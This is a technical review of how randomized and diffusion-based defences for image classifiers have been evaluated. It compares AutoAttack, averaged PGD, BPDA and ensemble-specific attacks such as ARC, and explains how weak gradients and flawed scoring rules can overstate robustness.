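Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* and planned to test it with the rand version of AutoAttack. They used 20 draws per step because more draws didn't lower accuracy any further in their trials. In a few cases, though, the standard version gave a lower robust accuracy than rand, so they ran both and reported the lower result each time.

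This was a sensible precaution, since a lower accuracy normally means a stronger attack. The standard version also has the advantage of trying nine target classes and including two extra attacks, one of which needs no gradient, but its APGD attacks don't average over draws.

Liu and colleagues attribute the odd result to the faulty selection rule. Both versions share that rule, so it doesn't by itself explain why rand would be weaker. But the standard version makes more single-draw checks, which gives a randomized model more chances to fail one. It also leaves fewer original images in the returned set, so the model's accuracy on that set can be lower on a fresh run too. The extra checks could therefore account for some of the standard version's apparent strength.

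Taking the lower of the two results also doesn't fix how either version selects altered images. If both return weak ones, the lower score can still be much too high.

### Why RobustBench excludes randomized models

Croce and Hein also helped build RobustBench, where they took a more cautious position than in their AutoAttack paper. The leaderboard accepts only models with a fully deterministic forward pass. Croce and colleagues doubt that averaging is always enough, and they point out that robust accuracy is defined differently when a model can change its answer between runs. Randomness also makes the estimated gradients noisier, which can weaken an attack without making the model more robust.

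Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and help to prove mathematical guarantees. They excluded randomized models from their leaderboard because they preferred reliable scores to being open to every defence. For similar reasons, two other rules exclude models whose gradients are generally zero and models that run an optimization loop before answering. The researchers accept that these rules could bias the leaderboard, and promised to lift them if reliable standard tests became available.

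It is unclear whether RobustBench's rule against randomized models is still formally in force in 2026. The leaderboard is still in use. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (2026) took adversarially trained models from it and described AutoAttack as a widely accepted test. The paper's selection includes 98 models for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, all published between 2018 and 2024.

The repair alone would be a weak reason to lift the rule, because Liu and colleagues tested it only on three diffusion purifiers and retrained versions of them. Croce and colleagues asked for a test that works across many kinds of defence.

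## PGD with averaging and AutoAttack on the same defences

AutoAttack relies on single draws, which is a good reason to expect weak results against random defences. Several researchers have run AutoAttack and averaged PGD against the same randomized models, first on random image transformations and later on diffusion purifiers. In each of their comparisons, accuracy was lower under averaged PGD, by 0.1 to 27 percentage points. How the attacker computed the gradient affected accuracy at least as much as which of the two attacks they used.

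### How BPDA flattered BaRT

Raff et al. reported that BaRT had 24 times the robust accuracy of earlier defences. They tested it using PGD with BPDA, because some of its transformations have no usable gradient. On the backward pass, they replaced most transformations with small neural networks trained to approximate them.

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt BaRT, whose official code was not public, and computed the gradient in several ways. They kept the rest of the attack the same, using averaged PGD with 40 steps of size 4/255 and a perturbation limit of 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNette photographs.

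| Gradient used in the attack | BaRT with 26 transformations | BaRT with 21 differentiable transformations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations (BPDA) | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact, with BPDA only where no gradient exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

When the defence used only differentiable transformations, attacking with the exact gradient left 26.1% accuracy, while attacking through trained imitations of the transformations left 65.3%. This 39-point difference comes entirely from the choice of gradient. Even treating every transformation as though it did nothing gave a stronger attack than using the imitations. BPDA also made the differentiable version look 13 points more robust than the full defence, although the better attack left both at about the same accuracy.

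Sitawarin and colleagues suggest several causes. Each output pixel of an imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the network can't reproduce a crop, which moves pixels much farther across a 224-pixel image. The attackers had also trained the networks on untransformed images, but during an attack they receive images already changed by other transformations. BaRT applied ten transformations in a row here, and a single bad approximation can spoil the gradient for the whole chain.

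### What held averaged PGD back

To rule out approximate gradients, Sitawarin and colleagues then built their own defence from differentiable transformations and tuned it to be as robust as they could. On ImageNette, the defence makes 20 copies of each photograph, applies 14 random transformations to each copy, classifies the copies, and averages their class probabilities.

Their baseline attack was ordinary averaged PGD, which computes the cross-entropy loss on each copy separately and averages the gradients. They compared it with other losses while varying the number of steps and draws:

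| Attack on ImageNette | 50 steps × 10 draws | 200 × 10 | 800 × 10 | 200 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 76.1% |
| Cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities | 82.4% | 71.1% | 65.1% | 68.5% |
| Difference between averaged class scores | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.5% |
| The same, with a modified backward pass | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 59.6% |

The final attack in the paper reduced the defence's accuracy to 6.3%, while the baseline attack left it at about 70%. Increasing the baseline from 200 to 800 steps lowered accuracy by less than two points, and doubling the draws didn't lower it at all, so someone who ran only the baseline would naturally have concluded that the defence keeps about 70% accuracy.

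Sitawarin and colleagues explain the failure by the noise in the gradient. They cite a result about smooth, convex problems, where the error after T steps with a gradient of variance σ² is of order

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

With m draws per step, the second term becomes σ/√(mT). When noise dominates, only the total number of gradients, mT, matters, much as in the random-walk model. To halve the error, the attacker needs four times as many gradients or a loss whose gradient is half as noisy. The formula is only a guide, because attacking a neural network is not a convex problem.

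Their preferred loss averages the scores over all copies, then subtracts the true class's score from the highest wrong-class score. The defence averages probabilities instead, yet this loss beat the one that matches the defence by about seven points at 800 steps. Converting scores to probabilities can make the gradient vanish when the model is confident. Matching the attack's averaging to the defence's is a sensible starting point, but not always the best choice.

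In a residual network, each block adds its output to its input, so a gradient can flow back through the block or around it. The modified backward pass halves the part that goes through. Other researchers had developed this trick to make adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. It suits a random defence because such a defence amounts to a huge collection of slightly different networks, and the attacker can sample only a few of them.

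Momentum made the largest difference. At each step, the attack adds the new signed gradient to a running total, after shrinking the old total by a factor μ. If the best direction stays constant, this has the same effect on the noise as averaging

$$\frac{1+\mu}{1-\mu}$$

draws, which is 19 draws for μ = 0.9 and 199 for μ = 0.99, compared with 1.7 for APGD. The best value of μ varied from one setting to another, so Sitawarin and colleagues used AggMo, an existing optimizer that keeps several running totals with different factors and moves by their average. AggMo without their loss brought accuracy down to 23%. Their loss and modified backward pass without momentum brought it down to 51%. The full combination reached 6.3%, but needed more than 1,000 steps before it began to level off.

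The defence normally picks new types of transformation, in a new order, for every copy. When the attacker used the same types in the same order for all the copies within a step and redrew only their settings, the baseline's accuracy fell from 70.8% to 51.4%. The measured variance of the signed gradient fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, where 1 would be pure noise. If all colour values are equally noisy, a single draw has the right sign about 59% of the time before the change and 62% after. In the random-walk model, that improvement halves the number of gradients an attack needs.

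This result also makes the table harder to interpret, because every attack in it except the baseline used the fixed order. Some of their advantage must come from the order rather than the loss. The 51.4% is lower than the 65.1% and 58.3% that the new losses achieved in 800 steps, so that run probably differed in some other way too.

### AutoAttack on the same transformations

Sitawarin and colleagues also ran the standard version of AutoAttack, modified to average ten draws per step. They generated the altered images once and then measured accuracy over ten fresh runs.

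| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | ImageNette, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack, standard, ten draws | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Averaged PGD (baseline) | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Their full attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

AutoAttack was much weaker than the baseline on both datasets, and too little computation can't be the reason. With ten draws per step, its two APGD attacks can use up to 10,000 gradients per image. On ImageNette, the baseline used only 500 gradients (50 steps with ten draws each) to reduce accuracy to 82.3%, compared with 85.5% under AutoAttack.

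The rand version did even worse. On fresh runs, the model correctly classified the ImageNette photographs altered by the attack 88.6% of the time, almost as often as the originals. AutoAttack itself reported 83.8% accuracy, counting a photograph as misclassified if the model made even one error at any point. So most of the attack's apparent successes were errors that the model would usually not repeat. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute this partly to attacks stopping at the first misclassification, which is similar to the flaw that Liu and colleagues later found in the code.

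Under the same generous rule, the standard version's count fell from 82.0% after the first attack to 77.3% after all four. This was still higher than the baseline's 70.8% on fresh runs, even though AutoAttack had many more chances to catch an error under that rule.

The table also shows that generalizing from one dataset can be misleading. Ordinary averaged PGD came within four points of the best attack on CIFAR-10 but fell 64 points short of the best attack on ImageNette.

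### The comparison on diffusion purifiers

Lee and Kim asked whether AutoAttack was still the better test once the attacker had a good gradient through a diffusion purifier. They compared it with averaged PGD on DiffPure and on ADP, an earlier purifier that adds noise to an image and cleans it in at most eight steps. Both attacks ran on the same 512 CIFAR-10 images, with a WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. PGD took 200 steps of 0.007 (about 1.8/255) with 20 draws per step. The rand version of AutoAttack used 100 steps and 20 draws. The attacker could compute the exact gradient for ADP, while for DiffPure both attacks used an approximation that shortens the cleaning process.

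| Limit | Defence | Averaged PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% | 16.76 points |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ADP | 33.48% | 59.53% | 26.05 points |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | DiffPure | 79.45% | 81.70% | 2.25 points |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ADP | 73.32% | 79.57% | 6.25 points |

The gaps are smaller under the ℓ2 limit partly because there was less accuracy to lose. AutoAttack reduced ADP's clean accuracy of 85.66% by about half as much as PGD did under either limit. For DiffPure, AutoAttack's reduction was 61% of PGD's under the ℓ∞ limit and 81% under the ℓ2 limit. DiffPure also adds less noise in the ℓ2 setting. With a larger classifier, WideResNet-70-16, the two attacks left DiffPure with almost the same accuracy under the ℓ2 limit, at 82.97% and 83.06%.

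Lee and Kim also varied the amount of noise the purifier adds. The gap between the attacks grew with the noise, which suggests that the randomness, rather than purification itself, makes AutoAttack less effective.

### Whether extra computation explains the gap

PGD took twice as many steps, but AutoAttack's rand version runs two attacks, so both could use up to 4,000 gradients per image. In practice AutoAttack used fewer, because it skips the second attack on any image that the first appears to have broken. PGD also used all its gradients in one run, while each of AutoAttack's runs had at most 2,000. 100 steps may have been too few, and one long run may be better than two short ones. Lee and Kim did not test PGD with 100 steps in this comparison, so their results don't rule this out.

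Later results make it unlikely that computation is the main reason. When Liu and colleagues fixed the rule AutoAttack uses to select images, its results came close to those of averaged PGD without more steps or draws. In *ADBM*, Li and colleagues also attacked DiffPure with two older methods, C&W and DeepFool, using 1,000 steps and 20 draws per step for each. Under an ℓ2 limit of 1, C&W left 74.8% accuracy and DeepFool left 78.3%. PGD left 60.8% with only 200 steps, and AutoAttack left 63.9%.

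Computation limits who can run such tests. Against DiffPure with its original 100 cleaning steps, a PGD attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step evaluates the diffusion network 400,000 times per image. Lee and Kim needed almost ten days on one A100 GPU for a single experiment in which the purifier used the network 30 times per image.

### How much the gradient contributed

The DiffPure paper uses the adjoint method to compute gradients, because ordinary backpropagation would have to store every intermediate result of the cleaning process, and these did not fit in memory. The adjoint method avoids this storage by treating the cleaning as a differential equation and solving a second equation backwards to obtain the gradient. In theory this gradient is exact, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

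Lee and Kim replaced it with what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same total amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so the attacker shortens the 100 cleaning steps to 20 and backpropagates through all of them. The attacker uses the shortened process only to compute the gradient, and still tests the altered image against the real defence.

Under averaged PGD, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the surrogate. Changing the gradient therefore lowered accuracy by 27.54 points, considerably more than the 16.76-point difference between AutoAttack and PGD. Accuracy was 50.12% with a ten-step surrogate and 62.93% with a four-step one, so an attacker who shortens the process too much loses most of the benefit.

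Lee and Kim also tested a deterministic form of DiffPure with ten cleaning steps, for which they could backpropagate through the real process. Accuracy under PGD was 70.47% with the adjoint gradient and 35.96% with the exact one. Because this test involved no surrogate and no randomness in the cleaning, it shows the effect of the adjoint method more clearly, with measured accuracy about twice as high as with the exact gradient.

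The choice of gradient may even determine which attack looks stronger. Yuezhang and Wei give 70.64% as the result of DiffPure's original AutoAttack evaluation, which makes it possible to set four figures side by side:

| Gradient | Averaged PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 74.38% | 70.64% |
| Surrogate | 46.84% | 63.60% |

AutoAttack seems slightly stronger than PGD with the adjoint gradient, but PGD is far stronger with the surrogate. The four-point difference in the first row may not mean much, because the 70.64% comes from a separate experiment that also used the lower result from AutoAttack's two versions. Still, comparing the attacks before fixing the gradient would have given no reason to abandon AutoAttack. The better gradient helped AutoAttack by only about seven points, presumably because its selection rule was already discarding good images.

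The weak gradient also affected conclusions about design. The DiffPure paper had reported that purification makes an adversarially trained classifier more robust. When Lee and Kim tested such a combination with averaged PGD, the classifier alone had 69.03% accuracy under attack, and adding purification lowered this to 58.24%, or 52.97% with more noise.

### Why BPDA was no better

Before DiffPure, most evaluations of purifiers used BPDA with the identity as a stand-in for the purifier. This assumes that a purifier returns something close to the clean image, so the attacker can ignore it when computing the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows that the identity approximates diffusion purifiers poorly. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, but diffusion purifiers make substantial structured changes even when there is no attack to remove.

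The cost was large in Lee and Kim's tests. BPDA left DiffPure at 81.45%, compared with 46.84% for PGD with the surrogate gradient.

BPDA also hid differences between defences. GDMP is a purifier that can guide the cleaning so that the result stays similar to the input image. Lee and Kim tested it without guidance and with two measures of similarity:

| GDMP version | Clean accuracy | BPDA | Averaged PGD, surrogate gradient |
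|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 87.70% | 75.23% | 38.44% |
| Squared pixel difference | 89.96% | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 74.02% | 6.88% |

The last version has hardly any robustness, but a designer who relied on BPDA would choose it because it has the best clean accuracy and appears to be about as robust as the others. The guidance pulls the cleaned image back towards the input, which contains the attacker's changes during an attack, so it probably preserves those too.

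### The replication, and what slows AutoAttack down

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with an exact gradient. They computed it with gradient checkpointing, which uses less memory but takes longer because it stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others. Their version of DiffPure took five cleaning steps without adding fresh noise, and its classifier was a WideResNet-70-16. Both attacks averaged 20 draws per step, and PGD took 200 steps.

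| Limit on CIFAR-10 | Averaged PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.2% | 62.7% | 20.5 points |
| ℓ1, 12 | 44.3% | 53.9% | 9.6 points |
| ℓ2, 1 | 60.8% | 63.9% | 3.1 points |

An ℓ1 limit caps the sum of the changes to the pixel values. The pattern matches Lee and Kim's results, with a large gap under the ℓ∞ limit and a small one under ℓ2. Since this gradient was exact, the surrogate can't have caused the gap.

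Li and colleagues suggest that randomness may disturb APGD's automatic choice of step size. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Liu and colleagues' repair tests it indirectly, because it changed how AutoAttack selects images but not the step-size rule. The repair lowered the purifiers' accuracy by 6 to 11 points under the ℓ∞ limit. If the effect were similar in Lee and Kim's experiment, the selection rule would account for between a third and two thirds of their 16.76-point gap on DiffPure. The step-size rule could explain some of the remainder, but nobody has isolated its effect in these comparisons.

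*ADBM* also brings together the successive evaluations of DiffPure under the 8/255 limit. The defence stayed essentially the same throughout:

| Evaluation | How it computed the gradient | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Skips the purifier | 81.40% |
| DiffPure's inventors (2022) | Adjoint | 71.29% |
| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Exact | 53.52% |
| Lee and Kim (2023) | Surrogate | 51.13% |
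| Li and colleagues (2024) | Exact | 45.83% |

Lee and Kim's figure here differs from 46.84% because it is for the larger classifier. Chen and colleagues already had an exact gradient, but Li and colleagues think that evaluation used too few steps or draws. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 warning by Gao and colleagues that evaluations of random pre-processing need enough of both. The result in the last row, with 200 steps and 20 draws, is about eight points lower than Chen and colleagues' result, so an exact gradient isn't sufficient without enough steps and draws.

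More computation than that didn't help. Doubling the draws to 40 gave 45.64% and doubling the steps to 400 gave 46.16%, both within the variation between runs. This is reasonable evidence that this attack had converged. But the baseline attack on random transformations also levelled off, at about 70%, even though a different attack reduced that defence to 6.3%.

### When the attack decides which defence looks better

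Averaged PGD is the stronger attack on these purifiers, but AutoAttack is stronger on adversarially trained models, which are deterministic, so testing both kinds of defence with the same attack favours one of them. Lee and Kim's results on CIFAR-10 show how large this effect can be. The results include Lee and Kim's own purifier, which cleans the image eight times with increasing amounts of noise and combines ten such runs into one answer. For each perturbation limit, the comparison uses the adversarially trained model with the highest accuracy under AutoAttack among those with a classifier of similar size.

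| Limit | Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Adversarial training | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | DiffPure | 46.84% | 63.60% | 46.84% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.82% | 70.47% | 55.82% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Adversarial training | 85.05% | 78.80% | 78.80% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | DiffPure | 79.45% | 81.70% | 79.45% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Lee and Kim's purifier | 83.59% | 86.48% | 83.59% |

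Under the ℓ∞ limit, Lee and Kim's purifier scores seven points higher than adversarial training against AutoAttack but ten points lower against PGD. DiffPure ties with adversarial training against AutoAttack and scores 19 points lower against PGD.

Lee and Kim compare the defences under PGD and conclude that purification is less robust than adversarial training. This is right for the ℓ∞ limit but less convincing for the ℓ2 limit. PGD used only 20 steps on the adversarially trained models, and it overestimated the robustness of the one in the ℓ2 comparison by more than six points. If each defence gets the lower of its PGD and AutoAttack scores, Lee and Kim's purifier beats that model by almost five points and DiffPure is about level with it.

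Whether random transformations beat adversarial training also depended on the attack. Sitawarin and colleagues compared their random defence with an adversarially trained network that kept 37.1% accuracy on ImageNette. Their defence kept 70.8% under ordinary averaged PGD but only 6.3% under their full attack. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network kept 45.3%, while the random defence kept 61.1% under AutoAttack and 33.8% under averaged PGD.

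Li and colleagues therefore use AutoAttack for adversarially trained models and averaged PGD for purifiers. This is fairer than using either attack for everything, but running both on each model would be safer. In their tests, the ranking also depended on the kind of change the attacker could make. The best adversarially trained model kept 70.7% accuracy under the ℓ∞ limit it was trained for, but only 8.5% under the ℓ1 limit. Their own purifier kept 47.7% and 49.6%, respectively.

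### Attacks that go lower than averaged PGD

In *DiffHammer*, Wang and colleagues argue that averaging can make an attack ineffective. The gradients from different runs of the purifier may point in conflicting directions, so that their average is a poor direction for attacking any of them. Their attack instead concentrates on the vulnerable runs. Averaging causes the same kind of problem with two classifiers when no single change can fool both, because the average margin then has no gradient. This problem would also explain why doubling the draws didn't strengthen the attack on DiffPure, since more draws only make the estimate of the average more precise, and the average may be a poor direction to follow.

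Kassis and colleagues blame DiffPure's reputation for robustness on inaccurate gradients and on tests that run the purifier only once on each altered image. They also challenge the usual explanation of why purification works, that the diffusion model moves an attacked image back towards natural images. According to their theoretical analysis, a gradient attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model, making its output adversarial.

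The scoring rule matters too. In their tests of DiffPure, vote accuracy and repeated-try accuracy under the same attack differed by 22 points, more than the gap between PGD and AutoAttack in Lee and Kim's test. At NeurIPS 2025, Kassis and colleagues described purification as collapsing once an evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions. That is fair for a system that lets attackers retry, but under that attack a vote over ten runs was still right 39% of the time.

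They also designed an attack that makes broad, smooth changes to an image instead of altering pixels independently. It uses a measure of perceptual similarity to keep the image looking like the original. Diffusion models are good at removing fine noise, but smooth changes resemble natural variation, so purification tends to leave them in place. *TARO* (2026), which proposes a newer purifier, reports that this attack with 20 draws per step reduced the accuracy of both a version of DiffPure and a one-step purifier to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The attack doesn't follow the usual limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, so this result isn't comparable with the 46.84% from averaged PGD.

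## Defences whose gradients mislead the attack

Averaging over more random draws makes a gradient more precise, but a precise gradient can still point the wrong way. Let g be the direction the attacker needs, and let $\hat g_m$ be the gradient averaged over m draws. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_m - g\|^2 = \|\mathbb{E}[\hat g_m] - g\|^2 + \frac{V}{m}$$

V is the variance of the gradient from one draw. The first term is bias, which stays the same however many draws the attacker takes. The second term is noise, which shrinks as m grows.

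Averaging more gradient draws makes an attack worse when the mean gradient has the wrong sign. For example, raising one colour value might help the attacker even though its gradient entry has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3. If the noise is Gaussian, a single draw has the right sign 47% of the time, but an average of 400 draws has it only 9% of the time.

The attacker's gradient can be biased for several reasons. A BPDA substitute may behave differently from the operation it replaces. The loss surface may be covered in small spikes, so that even an exact gradient reflects only the nearest spike. Cross-entropy gradients can vanish when the model is very confident. The attacker may also have the exact gradient of the wrong objective. More random draws won't fix any of these problems, so the attacker has to change what they differentiate.

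### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked one defence in stages and found that it had several of these faults. The defence copies the image at several resolutions, adds noise to each copy, and applies other random changes, such as shifts in contrast and colour. A network processes all the copies together, and small classifiers attached to several of its layers each score the classes.

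A function called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across the layers from that class's scores. For each class, it returns the third-highest result across the layers. This limits the influence of any single layer, but the gradient for a class then passes through only a few of the scores, and a tiny change to the image can change which ones.

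The defence had done well against AutoAttack. As further support for it, its inventors showed that optimizing a blank image towards "cat" without a perturbation limit produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and attacked 100 images from each dataset with a limit of 8/255. They averaged each result over ten runs. Each row below plain PGD adds a change to the attack above it:

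| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations made without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD was already stronger than AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues think the reason is its large number of steps, which helps with the randomness.

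To deal with the misleading gradient, the researchers next replaced CrossMax with a simple mean, attacked that version, and tested the altered images on the real defence. CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 21.4 points, more than with any later change to the attack, and without any averaging over draws. These images should have failed if CrossMax had been the source of the robustness, so CrossMax had instead been making it harder to find adversarial examples that also worked against it.

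EOT then reduced the noise in the gradient, which lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. These differences are small for 100 images, but they understate the value of averaging, because the attack in the last row also used more draws, as many as 100. That attack also added as many as 400 steps and replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which depends on the gap between class scores. The table doesn't separate the effects of these three changes. In another test, on 32 images, using too few draws clearly weakened the attack, but using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

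APGD also worked with a better gradient. With the mean in place of CrossMax and 100 draws per step, it reduced accuracy to 16.4% on CIFAR-10 and 16.8% on CIFAR-100. Zhang and colleagues then ran it for 1,000 steps, starting with a perturbation limit three times too large and tightening the limit during the run, which reduced accuracy to 13.8% and 15.9%. So APGD's step-size rule can't account for most of AutoAttack's failure here.

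Plots of the loss surface show both problems. With fresh randomness at every evaluation, the surface had many large spikes. Fixing the random numbers made it much smoother but left a significant local minimum that could trap an attack. Averaging smoothed the overall shape but left small spikes.

A test designed by Zimmermann and colleagues would have exposed the weak evaluation before anyone built a better attack. The test retrains the model's last layer so that every test image is known to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack should always succeed, but here it succeeded only 60% of the time.

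The first version of the report overstated its results because of a bug in the attack. Each stage could move 8/255 from the previous stage's output, which allowed perturbations ten times too large. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. For the corrected PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and scored them with a separate program.

### A front end that hides the weakness

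An evaluator might suspect from the start that CrossMax masks gradients, because it is an unusual operation. But Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced severe gradient masking with ordinary components. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch at a very low learning rate. The denoiser barely changes the image it receives, is fully differentiable, and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

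They tested single classifiers and random ensembles, which pick one of three classifiers for every prediction. These are their results for ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images:

| Attack | One classifier | One with a front end | Random choice of three | Random choice of three with front ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| Square | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
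| Zero-order PGD | 3% | 5% | 66% | 64% |
| BPDA with the identity | not run | 0% | not run | 3% |

Zero-order PGD estimates the gradient by changing groups of pixel values and measuring the effect on the loss. Like Square, it needs only the model's scores.

The front end stops PGD but has no effect on Square, while random choice stops Square but not PGD. Together they stop both, although the classifiers behind them have no robustness. BPDA succeeds because it skips the front end when computing the gradient, and the front end barely changes the image.

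The rand version of AutoAttack is poorly suited to such a model. It contains only APGD, which follows the masked gradients, and averaging 20 of them doesn't reveal the direction that the front end hides. It also leaves out Square. Boytsov and colleagues put Square back in and tested an ensemble whose classifiers had had light adversarial training, with a limit of 2/255:

| Attack, limit 8/255 | One model with a front end | Random choice of three with front ends |
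|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| After Square as well | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer from classifiers without front ends | 15.2% | 18.2% |

An ensemble had about 91% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but its true robust accuracy is no higher than about 18%. Boytsov and colleagues showed this with a simple transfer attack, running APGD on the classifiers alone and giving the resulting images to the full ensemble.

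The 1.6-point drop after Square is large enough to trigger AutoAttack's warning about misleading gradients. But with a random model, a drop of that size can also come from giving the model another chance to make an error, so the warning is harder to interpret.

### Random choice among different networks

Plain PGD did well against the random ensembles without front ends, even though each gradient came from one randomly drawn network. Boytsov and colleagues attribute this to the networks sharing an architecture, which lets the same altered image fool all of them. They then combined three different architectures, again with light adversarial training. Plain PGD left this ensemble at 64% accuracy, while AutoAttack with averaging reduced it to 29%. Random choice among dissimilar networks can defeat 50 steps of plain PGD, but Boytsov and colleagues didn't report whether a longer run with smaller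 steps would have closed the gap.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* shows that even an exact average over all the networks' gradients isn't always enough for an attack to succeed. The paper attacked BAT, a defence from *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020). BAT adversarially trains one network, then trains a second on images that fool the first. For each prediction, it picks one of the two networks at random, usually the first.

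For linear classifiers that score an image as $w_i^\top x + b_i$, with labels y = ±1, the gradient of the average loss is

$$-y\sum_i \alpha_i \lambda_i w_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the probability of picking classifier i, and $\lambda_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that classifier's confidence. PGD therefore behaves as if it were attacking a single classifier whose weights blend those of all the classifiers in the ensemble, even though the ensemble may contain no such classifier.

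PGD on the average loss can fail even when a successful attack exists. Suppose a defence picks one of two classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker may move the input by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. The first classifier makes an error if the input moves more than 0.8 to the right, and the second if it moves more than 0.8 upwards. Moving straight to the right fools the first classifier, so the defence errs half the time. PGD on the average loss instead moves the input diagonally, 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards, which fools neither classifier.

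If each classifier's margin falls by one for each unit moved, the average cross-entropy loss is 0.65 for the diagonal move and 0.58 for the move to the right. The diagonal move therefore increases the loss more, even though it causes fewer errors. Random restarts don't fix this, because the attacker keeps the run with the highest loss. On a BAT ensemble, PGD left 61.10% accuracy without a random start and 62.95% with ten random restarts. Gradients can also cancel completely, as they did for the two opposed classifiers when the attack began at the unaltered image.

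The paper's own attack, ARC, considers the networks one at a time and checks the ensemble's accuracy directly. It starts from the unaltered image and repeats these steps:

1. Take the networks in order, starting with the one the defence picks most often.
2. Approximate the current network by a linear function, and find the nearest boundary with another class and the shortest direction g towards it.
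3. Combine g with the move $\delta$ already chosen in this round, and rescale the result to the step size η:

$$\hat\delta = \eta\,\frac{\delta + \beta g}{\|\delta + \beta g\|}$$

4. If the boundary is less than η away, choose β large enough to cross it despite the moves made for the other networks.
5. Project the altered image back into the allowed set and compute the ensemble's exact expected accuracy. Keep the new move only if accuracy hasn't risen.

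In the example, with a step size of 1, ARC first moves to the right and fools the first classifier. For the second classifier, β is about 4, so the new move goes 0.24 to the right and 0.97 upwards, which fools the second classifier instead of the first. Either move reaches the 50% error that PGD did not.

ARC is guaranteed to find some successful perturbation for linear classifiers, provided one exists and every classifier is right to begin with. There is no such guarantee for deep networks, but it did much better than PGD on them:

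| Dataset and limit | First network alone, PGD | BAT, PGD on the average loss | BAT, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

(The paper abbreviates PGD on the average loss to APGD, for "adaptive PGD", so its APGD results have nothing to do with AutoAttack.)

A simple calculation would have shown that 61.10% was too high. PGD fooled the first network on 54.34% of the CIFAR-10 images when it attacked that network alone. BAT uses the first network about 90% of the time, so it would get each of those images right at most about 10% of the time. Even if it got every other image right, its overall accuracy would be at most about 51%. The attack on the average loss was therefore weaker than an attack on the first network alone.

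Attacking one member of an ensemble is a useful check, but it can miss most of the weakness. The paper also tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different vulnerabilities. Each network failed completely on images made to attack it but kept about 87% accuracy on images made to attack the others, so attacking one network would leave the ensemble with about 58% accuracy. PGD on the average loss reduced accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%.

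Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out when choosing between two networks can help. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the networks' error rates under the best attack on each, and let P be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either network but no single change fools both. Random choice is better than the more robust network alone exactly when

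$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When this holds, the defender should use each network half the time, which gives an error rate of $(\eta_1+\eta_2-P)/2$. For example, if both networks have 50% robust accuracy and P is 20%, the random pair has 60% robust accuracy. But a large P is hard to achieve because adversarial examples tend to transfer between networks.

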